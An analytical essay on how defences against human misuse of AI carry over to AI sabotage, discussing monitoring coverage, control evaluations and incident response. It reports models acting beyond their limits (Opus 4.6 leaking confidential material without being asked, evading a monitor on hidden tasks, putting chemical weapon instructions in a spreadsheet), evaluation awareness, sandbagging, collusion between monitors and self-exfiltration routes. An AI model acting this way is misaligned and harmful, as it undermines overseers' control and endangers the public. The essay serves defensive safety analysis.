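In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for severe risks from highly capable AI. They separate misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the model has bad intent, because defences against people differ significantly from defences against AI systems. They suggest treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who needs access to the company's systems but could abuse it.

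A developer has far more control over an AI model that might commit sabotage than over a user. It can read the model's written reasoning and internal activity, test it in thousands of simulated situations, and give each copy only the permissions its task requires. It can also monitor its own employees' coding agents without most of the privacy objections that customers raise.

But a model may behave well in a simulation because it recognises that it is in one. The UK AI Security Institute asked an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was a test. According to Anthropic, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

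Human attackers have a different advantage because they can move to another company's model after being banned. By contrast, a developer that monitors its own agents protects its own systems whatever its competitors do.

### Defining sabotage and finding examples of it

Anthropic can specify what a weapons classifier should block by listing subjects, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. No such list would work for sabotage, because an action like deleting a database could be routine or sabotage, depending on whether the owner wanted it deleted.

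OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows the same difference in its risk levels. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, the levels describe general abilities such as evading monitors. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control levels exploratory and says they may change substantially.

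Developers also have many more examples of misuse than of sabotage to learn from, including thousands of recorded jailbreaks and hundreds of banned accounts. As of February 2026, Anthropic's monitors and staff had found no sabotage in real use of its models that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. The serious break-ins that came to light that summer happened during tests.

Anthropic therefore creates artificial examples by instructing or training models to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified seven of ten odd behaviours. One of the three it missed was deliberately poor research, which people could mistake for a lack of skill. In another exercise, a researcher working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, but it had not explicitly trained them to hide what they were doing.

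The artificial sabotage exercises mostly used older and weaker models, while people with a financial reason to succeed have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's weapons classifiers. A high detection rate for artificial sabotage is therefore weaker evidence about real sabotage than a similar rate for weapons questions is about real weapons misuse.

### Two kinds of missing information

When someone asks a dual-use biology question, the developer may not know who they are or why they're asking, though vetting users can provide some of that information. A developer investigating possible sabotage knows which model acted but not why. A faulty experiment could be sabotage or a bug, and an agent that uses a password without permission could be starting a secret plan or just trying to finish its task.

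Asking the model for an explanation can help, at least for now. Anthropic found that models it had trained to lie about certain information readily admitted lying when pressed. In a separate study, stopping a model from confessing to a hidden objective took intensive extra training. More capable models may not confess so readily, and a developer can't verify a model's explanation the way it can verify a scientist's employer.

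### When three acts are enough

Greenblatt's plan for catching weapon builders works with a weak monitor because an attacker needs many answers from the model. A monitor that catches 5% of harmful acts has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100, but only about a 14% chance of catching at least one of three.

| Harmful acts needed | Chance of catching at least one, at 5% per act | Detection rate per act needed for a 99.4% chance |
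|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 14% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

To protect against three acts as well as Greenblatt's monitors protect against 100, a monitor would have to catch 82% of them. The number of acts that sabotage requires varies widely. Anthropic made rough estimates for Opus 4.6, including these five:

| Route to catastrophe | How often the model would have to misbehave | Difficulty of the hardest act | How much monitoring reduces the risk |
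|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor safety research across many tasks | Often | Low | Weakly |
| Sabotage of a few important safety projects | Rarely | High | Moderately |
| Hidden weaknesses in the company's code | Rarely | High | Moderately |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Rarely | High | Moderately |
| Keeping an unauthorised copy running inside the company | Moderately often | High | Weakly |

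Anthropic gives monitoring little credit on the first route because a monitor may have almost no chance of recognising any one piece of poor work as deliberate. The formula still suggests that this route should be the easiest to detect, since it involves the most acts. At the 2.1% detection rate in OpenAI's sandbagging test, 100 cases would give an 88% chance of at least one flag, but a reviewer would probably take a single flagged case for an honest mistake.

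Coverage matters as much as accuracy when there are few harmful acts to catch. Anthropic's monitor for its internal coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. If it checked every act and caught harmful ones at that rate, it would almost certainly catch at least one of three. But Anthropic guaranteed that the monitor would check only 10% of acts for most employees. At that coverage, it would have a 9.1% chance of catching each harmful act and about a 25% chance of catching at least one of three. The real chances should be higher, because the monitor also reads earlier actions in the same session.

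A low chance of detection can be acceptable if the damage is reversible. Anthropic thinks it could undo most of the harm from sabotaged safety research if it found the problem reasonably quickly. It thinks catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others. This reasoning works well for experiments that researchers can repeat, but not if a model has already copied its weights to a computer the company can't reach.

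The developer needs to block acts like that before they happen. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. These measures don't depend on recognising the model's intentions, so they can stop a first attempt. Anthropic designed many of its security controls to stop human attackers, but it expects them to hinder a misaligned model too.

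### One detection and every copy

A company's agents may run as thousands of copies at once with the same weights, which changes what the developer can do after it catches one of them.

Suppose 100 people each need three answers to cause serious harm, and the monitors catch 5% of their requests. About 86 of them would get all three answers without being caught, and banning the other 14 would not stop those 86. Suppose instead that 100 copies of one model each attempt three acts of sabotage, spread over several months, and the monitors again catch 5%. On average, the first act they caught would be the 20th. The developer could then withdraw every copy before most of the remaining 280 acts.

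That is a large advantage over bans, but it depends on two assumptions. The acts have to be spread out, because a withdrawal would come too late if all 300 happened within an hour. The monitor's misses also have to be independent, which is less likely for copies than for different people. A method that gets one copy past it would probably work for the others too, so all 300 acts could go unnoticed.

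The developer also has to be surer before withdrawing a model than before banning a customer, because a withdrawal affects every customer. Anthropic says "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. But most detections are ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 34 serious but ambiguous flags, and OpenAI still released it.

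Correcting a model is harder than correcting a classifier. After a jailbreak, the developer trains the classifier on the attack, and the attacker learns little from this. But training a model that has attempted sabotage to avoid whatever the monitor flagged could teach it to hide the behaviour instead, as Shah and colleagues warn. Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.6 directly to look good to its monitors. The developer needs to find out why the model misbehaved and should keep some tests out of the training to check whether the correction worked.

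A correction might also fix the problem only in the situation where the developer noticed it. Anthropic thinks dangerous goals that appear in unusual circumstances are harder to rule out than goals a model pursues everywhere. It also says a little further training can significantly change a model's behaviour, so nearly every newly trained version needs at least some of the tests again. The developer can't correct stolen weights or copies that people have already downloaded.

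### What works against both dangers

The Frontier Model Forum says methods for detecting and stopping harmful activity, such as classifiers, probes and language models, can apply to both misuse and misalignment. It thinks probes may be particularly useful against misalignment, because a model's internal activity could reveal a problem when its text looks harmless. But developers have to train probes on examples, and they have few real examples of sabotage.

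Staged review, which Anthropic uses for weapons questions, also works well for catching AI sabotage. Shah and colleagues recommend it for monitoring misaligned models. When Anthropic monitored its coding agents in early 2026, one model flagged suspicious items, another removed common false alarms, and a third step summarised what was left.

A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full conversations a week. A person can notice kinds of misconduct that nobody told the monitor to look for, but 20 conversations is a very small sample. More routine human checks can also become less reliable. Anthropic found that employees who approved their agents' commands often missed even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless.

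Red teams test misuse safeguards by acting as malicious users. To test safeguards against sabotage, they instead instruct or train the model to cause harm and see whether the safeguards stop it, which Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation. In one such test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on its assigned one. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning. METR expected that further training could produce a higher score, so 18% may understate what a determined saboteur could do.

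A single incident response process can also cover both weapons misuse and AI sabotage. OpenAI has one response plan for many kinds of AI safety incident, and it draws on reports from monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. OpenAI's main difficulty before the Hugging Face attack was connecting separate warnings, which a shared team should find easier. The team still needs different powers for each danger, because the person who can ban a customer may have no authority to stop a training run.

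### What does not carry over

Identity checks are among the most useful measures against misuse, but they don't help against sabotage by a model, because the developer already knows the model's identity. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three ways to protect against malicious users: resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring, and access limited to trusted people. It says the first two can also help against a misaligned model, but doesn't say this about the third. Against sabotage, the closest substitute for identity checks is to restrict what the model can do, for example by isolating it from the internet or requiring approval before it runs certain commands.

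The threat of prosecution doesn't carry over to AI sabotage either. Greenblatt wanted attackers to fear the police as well as a ban. A developer could withdraw or retrain a model, but that prospect might lead a misaligned model to wait until it could act unnoticed. Anthropic considers this strategy very unlikely in current models. If a model did use it, a long period of good behaviour would be much less reassuring.

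Topic filters are of little use against sabotage, which can happen in any subject. A model helping with an accounting system could leave a security weakness in it without mentioning anything dangerous. The developer can still filter certain actions, such as sending a very large file outside the company, but most harmful actions have no such obvious sign.

In his proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that his style of work on misuse would transfer well to AI control, which means preventing harm even if a model is misaligned. But he expected the practical solutions to "mostly be separate, though there could be some interactions".

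The evidence so far fits both his view and the Forum's, because the Forum's claim is about methods and his prediction is about complete systems. In early 2026, Anthropic used similar technology against weapons misuse and sabotage, but in two largely separate systems. Its monitors for weapons misuse covered much of the company's internal use but did not check for sabotage. For outside users, the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary ways to report a problem.

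The two systems may overlap more as customers give agents more work. OpenAI already checks all customer tasks in which Astra uses tools, so it could look for both weapons misuse and sabotage in the same record and process it only once. Each check would still need its own instructions, training examples, and rules about what to do next.

### When Opus 4.6 helped with chemical weapons

Weapons misuse and AI sabotage overlapped in Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The company had found that Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were more vulnerable to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some tests, they knowingly supported "efforts toward chemical weapon development", but only "in small ways".

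Anthropic let an automated auditor set up a simulated computer and ask Opus 4.6 to work on it. In one case, the auditor got the model to put detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. In another, the model worked on the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Detailed instructions are hard to reconcile with "small ways" unless they added little to what people could already find elsewhere.

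This was a misuse failure because the auditor played a user with a harmful purpose and the model's refusal training should have stopped it. Some of these kinds of misuse were absent or much rarer in text conversations, and Anthropic concluded that its usual training was probably less effective when the model worked through a screen. A developer could add refusal training for such tasks and a classifier that checks the documents the model produces. The tests covered the model's behaviour without external classifiers, so they don't show whether a real user would have received the instructions.

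The finding is also evidence about the model's values. Anthropic says the model helped knowingly, so a disguised request can't fully explain the failure. A model that reliably cared about preventing harm would refuse to help with a chemical weapon in a spreadsheet as well as in a conversation. This model's failure to do so suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the setting, and the argument that sabotage is unlikely relies on good behaviour carrying over to unfamiliar settings. A classifier could block the instructions, but it wouldn't make the model more trustworthy.

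However, this is weak evidence that the model would commit sabotage, because sabotage means working against the people it serves, and Opus 4.6 was too willing to do what it was told. Anthropic thought the model's failures generally came from trying to complete assigned tasks and did not suggest a hidden goal. METR was a little less reassured. It called the model's misbehaviour in testing weak evidence of some misaligned goals, though not a strong sign of consistent ones. It still mostly agreed that Anthropic had succeeded in giving the model a good character.

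The computer-use tests were a small pilot, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. Even in Anthropic's larger audit, an average score can hide the most serious cases. The company notes that a model giving detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps ruin a friend's birthday party.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* presented the finding mainly as a warning about misuse, although it also explained that the report concerned what models do largely by themselves. Anthropic's audit measures the finding with two scores, one for cooperation with human misuse and a broader one for misaligned behaviour, which combines such cooperation with harmful acts the model takes on its own initiative.

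A model can also oppose misuse too aggressively. In simulations where a large organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm, Opus 4.6 occasionally leaked confidential material to regulators or the press without being asked. It was secretly acting against its operator on its own judgement, and it could be wrong about the facts. Anthropic counts this as unintended behaviour. A developer therefore has to train a model to refuse harmful work openly without encouraging it to sabotage people it suspects.

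### Whether a model could weaken safeguards against misuse

Models help build and run the safeguards against misuse, so sabotage could weaken those safeguards. Language models write training examples for classifiers and summarise suspicious conversations. Anthropic says it used Opus 4.6 widely within the company, including for work on deployment safeguards. A misaligned model in these jobs could leave a gap in the training examples, dismiss conversations it should report, or write faulty code.

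The harm would occur only if a person then exploited the weakness, so this would be both sabotage and misuse. Shah and colleagues give a related example, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help steal its weights. They recommend combining the defences against both dangers in such cases.

Again, the developer's chance of catching the model depends on how many acts of sabotage it commits. Suppose people recheck a random 1% of the conversations that a model dismissed as harmless, and they recognise every mistake. If the model had wrongly dismissed 200 conversations, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If it had wrongly dismissed only three, the chance would be about 3%. A few faulty training examples might have little effect, but Huang and colleagues found that tampering with about 1% of the training examples could badly damage a classifier.

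Using one model to monitor another adds the risk of collusion, where the monitor deliberately overlooks the other's misconduct. Anthropic checked for this when testing Opus 4.6. In important parts of the testing, researchers spent tens of hours reading records, a substantial minority of which they chose without relying on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also put models in situations that might lead them to ignore another copy's misconduct and saw nothing concerning, but these tests were small and Opus 4.5 did most of the judging.

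Human involvement is an important part of Anthropic's case that the risk is low. The company says its argument would be in doubt if a model did nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function without regular, in-depth review by an expert. Avoiding this will become harder as models do more of the work.

Weapons classifiers have one advantage here, because outside testers can attack the finished system without trusting the model that helped build it. If sabotage seriously weakened a classifier, the testers should find it easier to get harmful answers. They could still miss a gap limited to one narrow subject, especially if the same model also helped choose the test questions.
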